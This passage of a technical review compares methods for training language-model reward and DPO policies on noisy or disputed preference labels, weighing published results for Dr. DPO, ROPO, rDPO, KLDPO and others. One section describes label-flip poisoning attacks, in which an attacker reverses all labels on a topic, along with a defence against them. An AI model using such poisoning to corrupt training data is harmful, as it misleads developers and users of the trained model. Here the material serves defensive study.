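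They attribute these results to making no assumption about the clean data, which also makes it impossible to recognise outliers. They therefore study how to estimate the centre of a distribution whose shape is known, such as a normal curve. When the worst-case set is restricted to curves of that shape, it is never wider than the interval from Huber's classical estimator, which limits the influence of outliers. However, the restricted set can be hard to compute and may even split into two separate intervals.

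### What the Bradley-Terry model contributes

The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about clean data, but it doesn't usefully constrain the labels for a single pair. It allows any preference probability between 0 and 1, so either label is possible and no split of the votes is evidence of an error.

Comparing several pairs is more informative, because the reward gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, then 98.8% must prefer A to C. A flip rate of 0.1 lowers these figures to 82%, 82% and 89% in the labels. But if the first two figures were really 82%, the third should be 95%. With enough labels, a developer would notice this discrepancy and could work out the flip rate, if she assumed it was uniform and below one half.

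Unfortunately, a minority can leave exactly the same trace. Suppose that nobody misclicks but one annotator in ten has the opposite tastes, with rewards of the same size and the reverse sign. If P is the probability that a majority annotator prefers A, the share of labels for A is

0.9 × P + 0.1 × (1 - P),

which is also the formula for a flip rate of 0.1. If each label comes from a different anonymous person, no amount of data can distinguish the two explanations. The Bradley-Terry assumption can reveal that a single reward does not explain the labels, but it cannot reveal whether the cause is error or disagreement.

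### Worst-case reweighting as a steeper loss

Outliers are a problem in practice as well as in theory. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that any solution of worst-case reweighting is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss function, one that gives more weight to examples the model gets badly wrong.

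For preferences, the KL worst case at a temperature of 1 shows this clearly. It minimises the log of the average of exp(l(m)), and since l(m) is log(1 + exp(-m)), this is the same as minimising the average of

exp(-m).

This is the exponential loss, which the AdaBoost algorithm also uses. The log loss limits the pull of any label to 1, but the exponential loss sets no limit. A wrong label with a margin of -5 has a pull of 0.99 under the log loss and 148 under the exponential loss, while a correct label with a margin of 2.25 has a pull of about 0.1 under both.

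Hu and colleagues compared ordinary training with worst-case reweighting, using linear models on eight classification datasets. They measured average error and error under the worst change in the mix of known categories. Reweighting raised average error in all twelve comparisons, sometimes only slightly. It also raised error under the worst mix in nine of them, although the method is meant to protect against changes in the data. On one version of a letter-recognition task, average error rose from 17.5% to 28.0% and error under the worst mix rose from 52.1% to 60.1%.

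Hu and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to outliers may explain these results, but they did not test this by adding or removing outliers. Their remedy, which is closely related to group DRO, lets the opponent reweight whole categories instead of single examples. A developer could group the data by known type, or by collection time and place. On the letter task, reweighting categories reduced the error under the worst mix to 43.0% but raised the average error to 34.2%.

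### Dropping the largest losses first

*DORO* tested the effect of outliers directly on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. Two worst-case methods, one based on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) and the other on a chi-squared set, had lower test accuracy than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply from one pass over the data to the next. The researchers then removed the 200 training examples with the largest losses, retrained the model, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. After that, both worst-case methods were stable and accurate.

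This result does not prove that the 1,000 examples were errors. Reoffending is hard to predict, so many of them were probably accurate records of people who did something unexpected. The next test, in which the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, is more informative about noisy labels. Ordinary training became slightly worse, while both worst-case methods lost much of their accuracy and became unstable again.

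The method that drops the largest losses before taking the worst case has two settings: epsilon, the share of examples to drop, and alpha, the share of examples in the smallest group to protect. The algorithm chooses which examples to drop afresh in each batch, so a dropped example can be used again once its loss has fallen. With an epsilon of 0.005, a batch needs at least 200 examples for the algorithm to drop one.

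The running example shows how this affects the fourth comparison, which has a loss of 2.0. The next table uses a KL worst case at a temperature of 1 and drops a quarter of the data. Its second column gives the worst-case loss if every label recorded the annotator's true preference.

| Explanation of the fourth label | With true labels | On recorded labels | After dropping the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
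| The annotator misclicked | 0.19 | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| She holds a minority view | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.20 |

Dropping an annotator's label gives almost the right answer if she misclicked. But if she meant it, the plain worst-case method is right, and dropping her label hides the poor service that people like her would receive.

The researchers also tested the method on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives the lowest accuracy on any group, in per cent.

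| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR after dropping | Chi-squared | Chi-squared after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

Dropping the largest losses helped in every case, but the 95% intervals overlap for the chi-squared set on CelebA and for both sets on CivilComments. It also made training steadier. With CVaR on CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across training fell from 21.5 to 16.8 percentage points, still well above the 8.6 for ordinary training.

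Two features of these experiments make them a poor guide to preference data. The best epsilon on CelebA was 0.005, while studies of preference labels have reported noise levels of 20% to 40%. The theory requires epsilon to be at least as large as the true share of outliers, so a developer might have to drop a fifth of the comparisons or more, which would remove many correct labels. The researchers also chose models using a validation set that recorded group membership. They tried several ways of choosing without that group information, and none worked well.

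The guarantee is also weak at high noise levels. It limits the average loss of the worst group to the larger of three times the training objective and

(3 × sigma / alpha) × square root of (epsilon / (1 - epsilon)),

where sigma is an upper limit on the root-mean-square loss over clean data. If the smallest group is 10% of the population and epsilon is 0.2, this comes to 15 × sigma. But a group of that size can never have an average loss above about 3.2 × sigma, whatever method the developer uses. For such a group, the guarantee adds information only if epsilon is below about 1.1%.

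### Combining outliers and shifts in one set

Other researchers have tried to handle both problems with a single ambiguity set. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, assume that an opponent first moves the clean data by a Wasserstein distance of up to rho and then replaces a share epsilon of it with arbitrary data. An ordinary Wasserstein set is poorly suited to the second step, because a few very distant points can create a large distance between two otherwise identical datasets. Nietert and colleagues therefore ignore the share epsilon that is hardest to match and measure the distance between the rest. They also exclude distributions that are too spread out.

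If the data have d features, and their variance is at most 1 in every direction, the extra loss compared with the best possible model is at most on the order of

L × (rho + square root of (d × epsilon)),

where L is how fast the best model's loss can change as the data move. If that loss depends on only k combinations of the features, k replaces d. A linear Bradley-Terry reward depends on the features only through the margin, so k is 1. With 4,096 features and an epsilon of 0.1, the square root falls from about 20 to 0.32.

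When rho is zero and the limit on spread is loose, the version that Nietert and colleagues can compute averages only the largest 1 - epsilon fraction of the losses. With epsilon at 0.25, it would drop the first of the four comparisons, which has the smallest loss, and keep the fourth. The objective would rise from 0.65 to 0.83, whereas trimming the largest loss would lower it to 0.2.

The limit on spread protects against examples with absurd features, but it gives no reason to suspect a flipped label on an ordinary pair of responses, because the features of that example are ordinary.

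Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that a single set of this kind really describes outliers in the test data. They make the same criticism of a set based on unbalanced optimal transport. Ordinary transport must match all the probability in one distribution with all of it in the other, while unbalanced transport can leave some unmatched for a penalty. The unbalanced method also uses prior knowledge to reduce the weight of examples that seem contaminated. It did better than both standard and outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO in its designers' tests, but they gave no explicit bound on its error.

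### Cleaning first and hedging second

Li and colleagues treat corruption in the existing data and a later distribution shift as separate problems, consistent with the argument from timing. They propose checking that any method for handling both reduces to standard learning from corrupted data when there is no later shift, and to standard DRO when there is no corruption.

Their own method assumes that:

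- the loss is a convex function of a linear prediction and cannot change faster than a fixed rate zeta;
- the clean examples are independent, and their features have a variance of at most sigma² in every direction;
- an opponent may inspect the clean sample and replace a share epsilon of it with arbitrary examples; and
- the later shift is a Wasserstein change in the features, with labels fixed.

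The last assumption simplifies the hedging because the worst case again reduces to the average loss plus a norm penalty, rho × zeta times the norm of theta. The remaining difficulty is minimising that sum on clean data when only corrupted data are available.

The gradient of the average loss is an average of feature vectors, each multiplied by the slope of its loss. Corrupted examples distort this average, so Li and colleagues replace it with a robust estimate. They rely on the statistical result that a small group of points that shifts an average far in one direction must also create unusually high variance in that direction. An algorithm can look for such directions and filter out the points responsible.

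Each round of training multiplies the feature vectors by their current slopes, computes the robust average, takes a step on theta that includes the penalty, and then updates the slopes. The slopes are bounded, so they cannot make clean examples look like outliers. The slope updates can use the corrupted data without invalidating the guarantee. The final theta is a weighted average of the thetas from all rounds.

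With on the order of d × log(d)/epsilon examples, up to factors that depend on the size of theta, the method gets within

a constant × sigma × zeta × square root of epsilon × ||theta||

of the best worst-case loss, where theta is the best set of weights. The number of features affects how much data the method needs but not the size of this error.

A linear Bradley-Terry reward largely meets the assumptions. The log loss is convex, and zeta is 1. If a developer puts the two responses in random order and records which one won as the label, the feature differences average zero, as the theory requires. Their variance is bounded if the features are bounded. The theory does not restrict how labels arise, and a flipped label counts as a replaced example. The independence assumption is more doubtful, because one annotator often judges many pairs and several pairs often share a prompt. The theory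 does not cover a language model that learns its own features.

The guarantee is still of limited use for common labelling errors. If sigma is 1 and ||theta|| is 2, the error bound is 0.2 times the constant at an epsilon of 0.01 and 0.89 times at an epsilon of 0.2, while a reward that scores every option equally has a loss of only 0.69. The filter may also miss most flipped labels, because reversing a label doesn't make the features any more extreme. These methods are better suited to handling strange examples inserted by an attacker than ordinary ones misjudged by a tired annotator. The assumed shift also keeps labels fixed, so it doesn't cover future users who want different things.

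### Telling an error from a minority view

Anonymous single labels cannot separate errors from disagreement, so a developer needs more information, most simply a record of who gave each label. Suppose an annotator disagrees with the majority on three easy questions about the length of answers. The probability of this is 0.001 if everyone misclicks independently one time in ten, and about 0.1 if one person in ten consistently prefers short answers. If the two explanations were equally plausible beforehand, a minority taste is now about 100 times as likely as misclicks.

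Repeated labels help most in telling mistakes from minority views when they come from the same person. If people misclick one time in ten, someone who misclicked would probably give the other answer when asked again, while someone with a settled minority view would repeat the first. Asking different people about the same pair doesn't distinguish the two, because about 10% would disagree with the majority whether they had misclicked or held a minority view. It does reduce sampling error and show which pairs divide opinion.

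Checking a small set of labels can show the flip rate, including whether it exceeds one half, but the set must be large enough to give a precise estimate. In the example with 82% of labels for A and a true flip rate of 0.1, checking 100 labels would typically give a 95% interval for the flip rate from about 0.04 to 0.16. Correcting the labels with the two ends of that interval gives estimates of the preference for A from 0.85 to 0.97. Checking 1,000 labels narrows the range of estimates to between 0.88 and 0.92.

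Who checks the labels also matters, because experts who share the majority's tastes might mark every minority label as a mistake. It is safer to ask the original annotators to judge the pair again, with more time and without seeing their first answer.

None of this identifies an annotator who is consistently wrong. An annotator who always picks the longer answer to save effort will repeat that choice and follow the same pattern across questions, just like someone who likes long answers. A developer can catch this by mixing in questions with a known right answer, such as a pair in which the longer response contains a false calculation. There is no such test for matters of pure taste, and the developer has to decide whose preferences the model should serve.

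## What label-flipping experiments on language models show

Researchers can avoid having to tell errors from minority views by creating the errors themselves. They flip a randomly chosen share of the labels in a preference dataset, train one model with plain DPO and others with robust losses, and test them all on labels they haven't flipped.

Most of these tests measure either preference accuracy or win rate. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model's reward ranks the two responses as the annotator did. Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model or a reward model, prefers the trained model's response to an alternative. The alternatives differ between experiments, so win rates from different papers are not comparable.

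The original labels also contain mistakes, so a dataset with no added flips still has some noise. If 20% of the labels were wrong to begin with, flipping 40% of all labels at random would leave 44% wrong.

### Dr. DPO with up to 40% of labels reversed

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Dr. DPO gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns a low probability. The data came from Anthropic HH, a set of about 170,000 conversations with AI assistants. For the win rates, GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the ones that annotators had preferred. All figures are percentages.

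| Method | Accuracy, 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Win rate, 0% flips | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO is 3.6 points more accurate than DPO when 40% of labels are flipped, but it is 2.6 points ahead with no added flips. Over this range, DPO loses 8.4 points and Dr. DPO loses 7.4. rDPO, which corrects every label for an assumed flip rate, starts lower than Dr. DPO but loses about the same amount, 7.3 points. Label smoothing (cDPO) does no better than DPO, with accuracy falling from 63.5% to 55.3%.

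Wu and colleagues attribute the initial lead to mistakes in the original labels. That is plausible, since Chowdhury and colleagues found that assuming a flip rate of 0.1 helped on this dataset. But preference accuracy also favours Dr. DPO as a measure. At its default setting, the method maximises the average probability of the recorded labels, which is closer to counting correct rankings than the log loss is, and preference accuracy does not penalise overconfidence.

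The win rates are harder to explain. Dr. DPO's win rate rises by five points when 40% of the labels are reversed, although even a method that ignored every wrong label would only match its result on the original data. The flips may have kept the model from overtraining, or the rise may be chance. With 500 test prompts, for example, the difference between two win rates would have a standard error of about three points. Wu and colleagues report one figure per method, without error bars. They also attribute the 56.7% to DPO in their text, but their table lists it under Dr. DPO.

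They repeated the win-rate comparison on a larger model, Llama-2-13B. Dr. DPO scored 63.7%, rDPO 60.5%, DPO 59.1% and cDPO 53.5%.

### The same losses in other researchers' hands

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, did not find Dr. DPO's lead over DPO on data without added flips. They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model, and compared each method's responses with DPO's on seven sets of prompts. Averaged over each method's 21 results, Dr. DPO won 49.8% of comparisons, rDPO 48.7% and cDPO 46.1%, so none of the three improved on DPO. ROPO, which filters doubtful comparisons out of the training data, won 56.9%.

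PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues' own method, had a win rate of 59.0%. It uses the model's margin to estimate whether each label is correct, reversed or a tie, and trains on the opposite label when a reversal seems likely. When they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge for the 7-billion-parameter model, PLC-DPO and ROPO had similar win rates on one test set (56.8% and 56.5%) but differed more on another (61.3% and 55.0%). The second set has only 80 questions, so each win rate on it has a standard error of more than five points.

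*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) flips 10% to 30% of the preference labels and averages results over three training runs. A reward model compares each method's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO trained on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the flips did no harm. Plain DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped to 34.5% with 30% flipped.

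Both rDPO and cDPO received the true flip rate, which a developer would not normally know. Even so, rDPO averaged only 45.3% across the flip rates, compared with 40.7% for DPO and 36.8% for cDPO. In theory, cDPO's smoothing worsens the effect of label noise, but rDPO recovers the true preferences with enough data. The shortfall of rDPO therefore suggests that its extra variance, or the network's ability to memorise labels, matters in practice.

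With flipped labels, PLC-DPO averaged 54.0% in this test and the reliability-weighted method averaged 54.1%, both higher than DPO's average without flips. The reliability-weighted method also scored higher with flips than without (52.8%), as Dr. DPO had. For both methods, accuracy on clean preference labels fell slightly while the win rate rose, so part of the gain in win rate must come from something other than learning the correct labels.

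*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) also tests flip rates up to 40% on HH and UltraFeedback, with 20,000 training comparisons from each. It reports that its two losses improve policies more reliably than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and ROPO. One of them, the sigmoid loss, is one minus the probability of the recorded label. If both methods average over the whole dataset, minimising the average sigmoid loss is the same as minimising Dr. DPO's loss at the default temperature, so the result gives some indirect support to Dr. DPO. The researchers tested for significance over ten random seeds, which varied the sampled responses but not the training runs.

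### ROPO's loss, filter and extra data

Liang and colleagues tested ROPO on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, using three datasets and GPT-4 as the judge. When they flipped 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate on Mistral-7B fell from 90.6% to 82.7%, and ROPO's fell from 91.1% to 87.7%. The 90.6% figure comes from a published DPO model rather than one they trained themselves, so differences in training may also have affected the size of DPO's fall.

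The gaps were much larger on summaries of Reddit posts. With no added flips, ROPO scored 79.0% and DPO 63.0% on Mistral-7B. With 40% flips on Llama-2-7B, ROPO scored 79.2% and DPO 35.2%. ROPO's figure comes from its third pass over the data and DPO's from its second, but the extra pass is not the main reason for the gap. ROPO had already reached 70.8% after two passes, and a third pass made DPO slightly worse.

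ROPO also generates new responses for each pair it discards, and trains on comparisons that treat the original responses as better than the new ones. Liang and colleagues measured the effect of each component using Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback. With 40% of labels flipped, changing the loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding the new responses lowered it slightly to 87.7%. They call filtering the most effective component, but changing the loss raised the win rate by about twice as much. With no added flips, the new loss alone did worse than DPO, and ROPO outperformed DPO only when the new responses were included.

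The filter finds many of the flipped labels but also discards many other labels. On the Reddit data, 60% of the comparisons in the highest-loss fifth under ROPO had artificially flipped labels, compared with about 34% under DPO.

A developer could instead clean the data before training. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of cleaning methods, combined its two best methods with seven alternatives to DPO, including rDPO, and found that cleaning raised reward in most settings. A robust loss is therefore worth comparing with ordinary training on both cleaned and noisy data.

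### DPO-PRO and reversed preferences

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* tests DPO-PRO, which trains against the least favourable preference probability near each soft label. The researchers train Phi-3-mini, which has about 3.8 billion parameters, on 60,000 UltraFeedback comparisons. They take the true preference for each pair from a reward model and convert it to a soft label, the average of the labels that random flips at the chosen noise level would produce. The next table gives the win rate according to a reward model, the average reward, and the win rate according to GPT-4o-mini.

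| Measure | Noise | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, radius 0.008 | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model win rate (%) | 0 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| | 0.3 | 28.2 | 29.1 | 27.8 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| | 0.6 | 21.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 23.2 | 24.1 |
| Average reward | 0 | 877 | 898 | 924 | 913 | 781 |
| | 0.3 | 729 | 754 | 713 | 695 | 656 |
| | 0.6 | 400 | 419 | 447 | 500 | 499 |
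| GPT-4o-mini win rate (%) | 0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.2 | 41.7 | 40.3 |
| | 0.3 | 36.2 | 38.8 | 35.2 | 33.3 | 33.5 |
| | 0.6 | 27.0 | 25.5 | 28.8 | 29.0 | 28.0 |

The researchers write that DPO-PRO does better than both baselines on the reward-based measures at every noise level. But in the table, at a noise level of 0.3, Dr. DPO ranks first on all three measures, plain DPO ranks second, and every version of DPO-PRO ranks below them.

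At a noise level of 0.6, every preference ends up on the wrong side of 0.5, and all the soft labels lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With a radius of 0.1, DPO-PRO treats them all as ties, so its objective is lowest when the model learns nothing from the data. It leads at this noise level because it resists misleading labels, not because it recovers the true preferences. The table leaves out the natural baseline, the model before preference training, which might have scored higher than any of the trained models.

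Treating weak preferences as ties also explains why the largest radius does poorly at lower noise. At a noise level of 0.3 and a radius of 0.1, DPO-PRO treats every true preference weaker than about 88% as a tie. Dr. DPO instead strengthens whichever preference most labels support, which gives it the lowest win rates at a noise level of 0.6.

An earlier version, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, notes that reward scores measure only part of the training objective, which also penalises drift from the reference model. A model with a lower score could therefore have drifted less, but neither version's table shows how far the models drifted.

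### KLDPO and WDPO when preferences change

Xu and colleagues designed KLDPO and WDPO for preferences that change after training, and tested both methods on such changes without flipping any labels. In the first test, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, on preferences for text that expressed mostly fear, then gradually changed the test preference to anger. DPO did best near the training preference and got worse as the test preference moved away from it. KLDPO and WDPO stayed fairly steady and did better than DPO after the change, which is the trade-off worst-case training should produce.

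For the second test, Xu and colleagues used a reward model that scores qualities such as truthfulness and coherence separately. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on three sets of labels, each giving equal weight to a different pair of qualities, and tested it on five measures. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five with every set of labels, including on the measures that had determined those labels. A worst-case method would normally do slightly worse on those measures, so ordinary regularisation may account for part of the gain. They trained every model for four passes over the data, although in their next test DPO did best on a model of this size after two.

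That test used standard benchmarks of ability. The same reward model made the training labels by picking the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt. KLDPO's temperature was 0.01 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.005 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | DPO, 8B | KLDPO, 8B | DPO, 3B | KLDPO, 3B | WDPO, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
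| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Reasoning over long stories (MuSR) | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The gains in mathematics and instruction following are large, but MuSR falls by eight points at 8B. DPO's mathematics score of 0.03 is suspiciously low, because the smaller 1B model scored 0.08 after the same kind of training. DPO probably damaged the larger model's mathematics, or at least the format of its answers. If so, a method could produce the same gains just by changing the model less. Xu and colleagues do not report scores from before training, which would show whether DPO lowered them.

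### Errors in rankings

Wu, Qian and colleagues tested two worst-case reweighting methods, KLDPO and the total variation version of DPO from Mandal and colleagues, on data with wrong labels. They used UltraFeedback, where each prompt has four responses ranked by quality, and corrupted some rankings by either swapping the two adjacent responses with the closest scores or moving a worse response to the top.

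They measured success by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the model ranks held-out responses exactly as the clean data do, 0 if there is no relation and -1 if the order is reversed. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Corrupted rankings | DPO | Total variation | KLDPO | Ordinary ranking loss | Robust ranking, radius 0.05 | Radius 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
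| None | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Close pair swapped in 40% | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Close pair swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Worse response first in 40% | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Worse response first in all | 0.039 | -0.056 | -0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Both reweighting methods do slightly better than DPO when the errors swap similar responses, and worse when the errors rank a poor response first. This fits the theory, since the methods give extra weight to labels that contradict the model. However, on the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, when 40% of rankings put a poor response first, KLDPO scored 0.263 and DPO 0.244.

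The robust ranking loss has the highest score in every row with errors, but most of its advantage over DPO comes from using whole rankings. When all the rankings have a worse response first, the ordinary ranking loss raises tau from DPO's 0.039 to 0.103, and the robust version adds another 0.043. With the radius doubled to 0.10, the robust version scores lower than the ordinary ranking loss.

Strong reweighting did harm throughout. On Qwen3-0.6B with close pairs swapped in 40% of the rankings, KLDPO's tau was 0.206 at a temperature of 0.05 and 0.267 at 1.0, the mildest setting. Plain DPO's was 0.266. Xu and colleagues had used temperatures of 0.1 or less. The total variation method's tau fell from 0.270 at a radius of 0.1 to 0.119 at 0.8, whereas Mandal and colleagues had found that DPO tolerated a radius of 1.0.

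Many of the differences may be too small to trust. Wu, Qian and colleagues report a tau of 0.284 in one table and 0.261 in another for what appears to be the same model, radius and clean data. That gap is larger than the robust ranking loss's advantage over the ordinary one in most of their tests with label errors.

They also trained models online, with a reward model ranking each new list of four responses. Before this training, GPT-4 chose Qwen3-8B's response over the dataset's preferred one on 24.6% of prompts. The figure was 23.8% after training without the robust term, 28.9% with the robust term at a radius of 0.05, and 25.8% at a radius of 0.10.

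### Flips that an attacker chooses

Random flips are spread over the whole dataset, so correct labels on similar pairs can reveal them. An attacker can instead reverse every label on one topic, and a model that fits the data will then assign high probability to the false majority labels. Dr. DPO would give less weight to the few labels that favour the better answer, and a loss-based filter would discard them.

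Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, therefore ignore the loss. Their defence, mainly for log-linear policies, relies on the fact that reversing a label in DPO always changes its pull on the model's margin by 1. If the model gives a label a probability of p, the label pulls on the margin with a strength of 1 - p, and the reversed label would pull the other way with a strength of p. The effect of a reversal on the model's parameters then depends only on beta and the difference in features between the two responses, so a developer can calculate it before training.

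The defence assumes that at most K labels have been reversed and drops the K comparisons with the largest differences in features. A softer version only reduces their weight. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attack that reverses at most K labels can then move the model from the one that DPO would learn from clean labels. However, comparisons with large differences in features are also informative when their labels are correct, so the defence discards useful data when there has been no attack.

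They compared these defences with methods including Dr. DPO, rDPO, KLDPO and WDPO on three preference datasets. Dropping comparisons helped most when the flipped labels were on pairs with large feature differences, and the softer version kept more of the clean information. Some of the tested losses give suspicious labels more weight and others give them less, but the results provide little evidence about large networks, because the features of a log-linear policy stay fixed.

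### Results by type of error

The next table compares the language-model results. "Doubtful labels" are labels that contradict the model, and their weight is given relative to that of other labels. The DPO-PRO rows use the best radius at each noise level.

| Errors in training labels | Method | Weight on doubtful labels | Measure | DPO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% random flips | Dr. DPO | Lower | Accuracy, Pythia-2.8B | 55.2% | 58.8% |
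| 40% random flips | ROPO | Lower | Win rate, Mistral-7B | 82.7% | 87.7% |
| 40% random flips | rDPO | Same correction for all | Accuracy, Pythia-2.8B | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| 10% to 30% random flips | rDPO | Same correction for all | Win rate against DPO on original labels | 40.7% | 45.3% |
| 10% to 30% random flips | cDPO | Same correction for all | Win rate against DPO on original labels | 40.7% | 36.8% |
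| Noise of 0.3 in soft labels | Dr. DPO | Lower | Reward-model win rate, Phi-3-mini | 28.2% | 29.1% |
| Noise of 0.3 in soft labels | DPO-PRO | Higher | Reward-model win rate, Phi-3-mini | 28.2% | 27.8% |
| Noise of 0.6 in soft labels | Dr. DPO | Lower | Reward-model win rate, Phi-3-mini | 21.8% | 21.4% |
| Noise of 0.6 in soft labels | DPO-PRO | Higher | Reward-model win rate, Phi-3-mini | 21.8% | 24.1% |
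| Worse response first in all rankings | KLDPO | Higher | Kendall's tau, Qwen3-8B | 0.039 | -0.016 |
| Worse response first in all rankings | Robust ranking | Higher | Kendall's tau, Qwen3-8B | 0.039 | 0.146 |
| None added | Dr. DPO | Lower | Average win rate against DPO, three models | 50% | 49.8% |
| None added, different test | KLDPO | Higher | Instruction following, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.75 |

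When fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random, giving doubtful labels less weight usually beats plain DPO by a few points. The evidence for giving them more weight comes mainly from tests with changed preferences. None of the language-model tests in the table ran KLDPO and Dr. DPO on the same flipped labels, so the choice between them rests more on theory than on direct comparison.

Nearly all label-flipping experiments reverse labels regardless of who is judging or what the responses contain. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) is an exception because it also reverses labels according to length, so that shorter responses seem better. Its method, which gives less weight to comparisons whose margins are sensitive to small changes in the model, beat other robust losses on both kinds of flip. However, with 20% random flips on Mistral-7B, it was only slightly ahead of Dr. DPO after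 a correction for judges' preference for long answers.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss with a separate flip probability for each comparison. A comparison has no influence when its flip probability is 0.5, and above 0.5 the model learns the opposite preference. Separate probabilities fit real errors better than a single rate, provided that the model can estimate them from the same noisy data.

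Another weakness is that almost every win rate comes from a language model or a reward model acting as judge. If the judge favours long or confident answers, a model trained with a robust loss can score well by giving more of them. Most of the researchers also tested their method against baselines they had set up themselves, and their method usually came first. Dr. DPO had a clear lead in its designers' tests but tied with DPO in those of Cho and colleagues, which suggests that the dataset and the tuning matter as much as the loss.

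The models have at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A larger model might detect more of the wrong labels because it starts training with more knowledge, or it might memorise them more easily. Some of the researchers behind Dr. DPO and ROPO worked at Alibaba, and some of those behind KLDPO and WDPO worked at Google DeepMind and Tencent. These companies all build large models, but none of the papers reports that a developer has used one of these losses to train a released model.

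## Robots, control and learning from demonstrations

Experiments on language models usually rely on a judging model to compare responses. Researchers who work with simulated robots don't need one, because the simulator calculates a true reward, such as how far the robot has moved forward. They hide this reward from the learning system, use it to generate preference labels, and then measure the trained robot's total reward (its return). If they reverse some of the labels, they can measure directly how much the errors reduce the return.

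Each label usually compares two short clips of behaviour. The reward model scores every step, and the two clips' total scores go into the Bradley-Terry formula. A wrong label on two 50-step clips therefore changes the rewards of up to 100 steps. In many systems the robot trains on the learned reward while labelling continues, so early errors also affect which movements the annotators see later.

### Simulated teachers

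*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, replaces the human annotator with simulated "teachers" that know the true reward but do not always report it faithfully. *RIME* (2024), which proposes a way to filter noisy labels, uses the same teachers. They include:

- a random teacher, which follows the Bradley-Terry model and so mostly errs on close pairs;
- a mistaken teacher, which reverses the correct label with a fixed probability, however clear the difference;
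- a skipping teacher, which gives no label when both clips earn little reward;
- an indifferent teacher, which gives each clip a label of 0.5 when their totals are close; and
- a short-sighted teacher, which gives more weight to the end of a clip.

The mistaken teacher flips labels at a uniform rate, as rDPO assumes. The skipping teacher makes no errors, but it skips comparisons between two poor clips. Almost all of an untrained robot's clips are poor, so this teacher skips most comparisons early in training.

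The short-sighted teacher, which gives more weight to later steps in a clip, is the hardest to detect. Suppose one clip earns rewards of 3, 3 and 0, and another earns 1, 1 and 2. The first has the higher total, 6 against 4. But if each step counts half as much as the one after it, the scores become 2.25 and 2.75, and the teacher prefers the second clip. Because the teacher makes this error consistently, a reward model can learn it and fit the wrong labels well, so a method that looks for large losses will not find them.

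### A separate scale for each comparison

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use DRO to address a different problem. A label records which clip is better but not by how much, and the Bradley-Terry model converts every reward gap into a probability in the same way. Their method gives each comparison its own scale, tau, and minimises

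tau × l(m/tau) + (rho - log 2) × tau

over both the reward model and tau, with tau between a lower and an upper limit.

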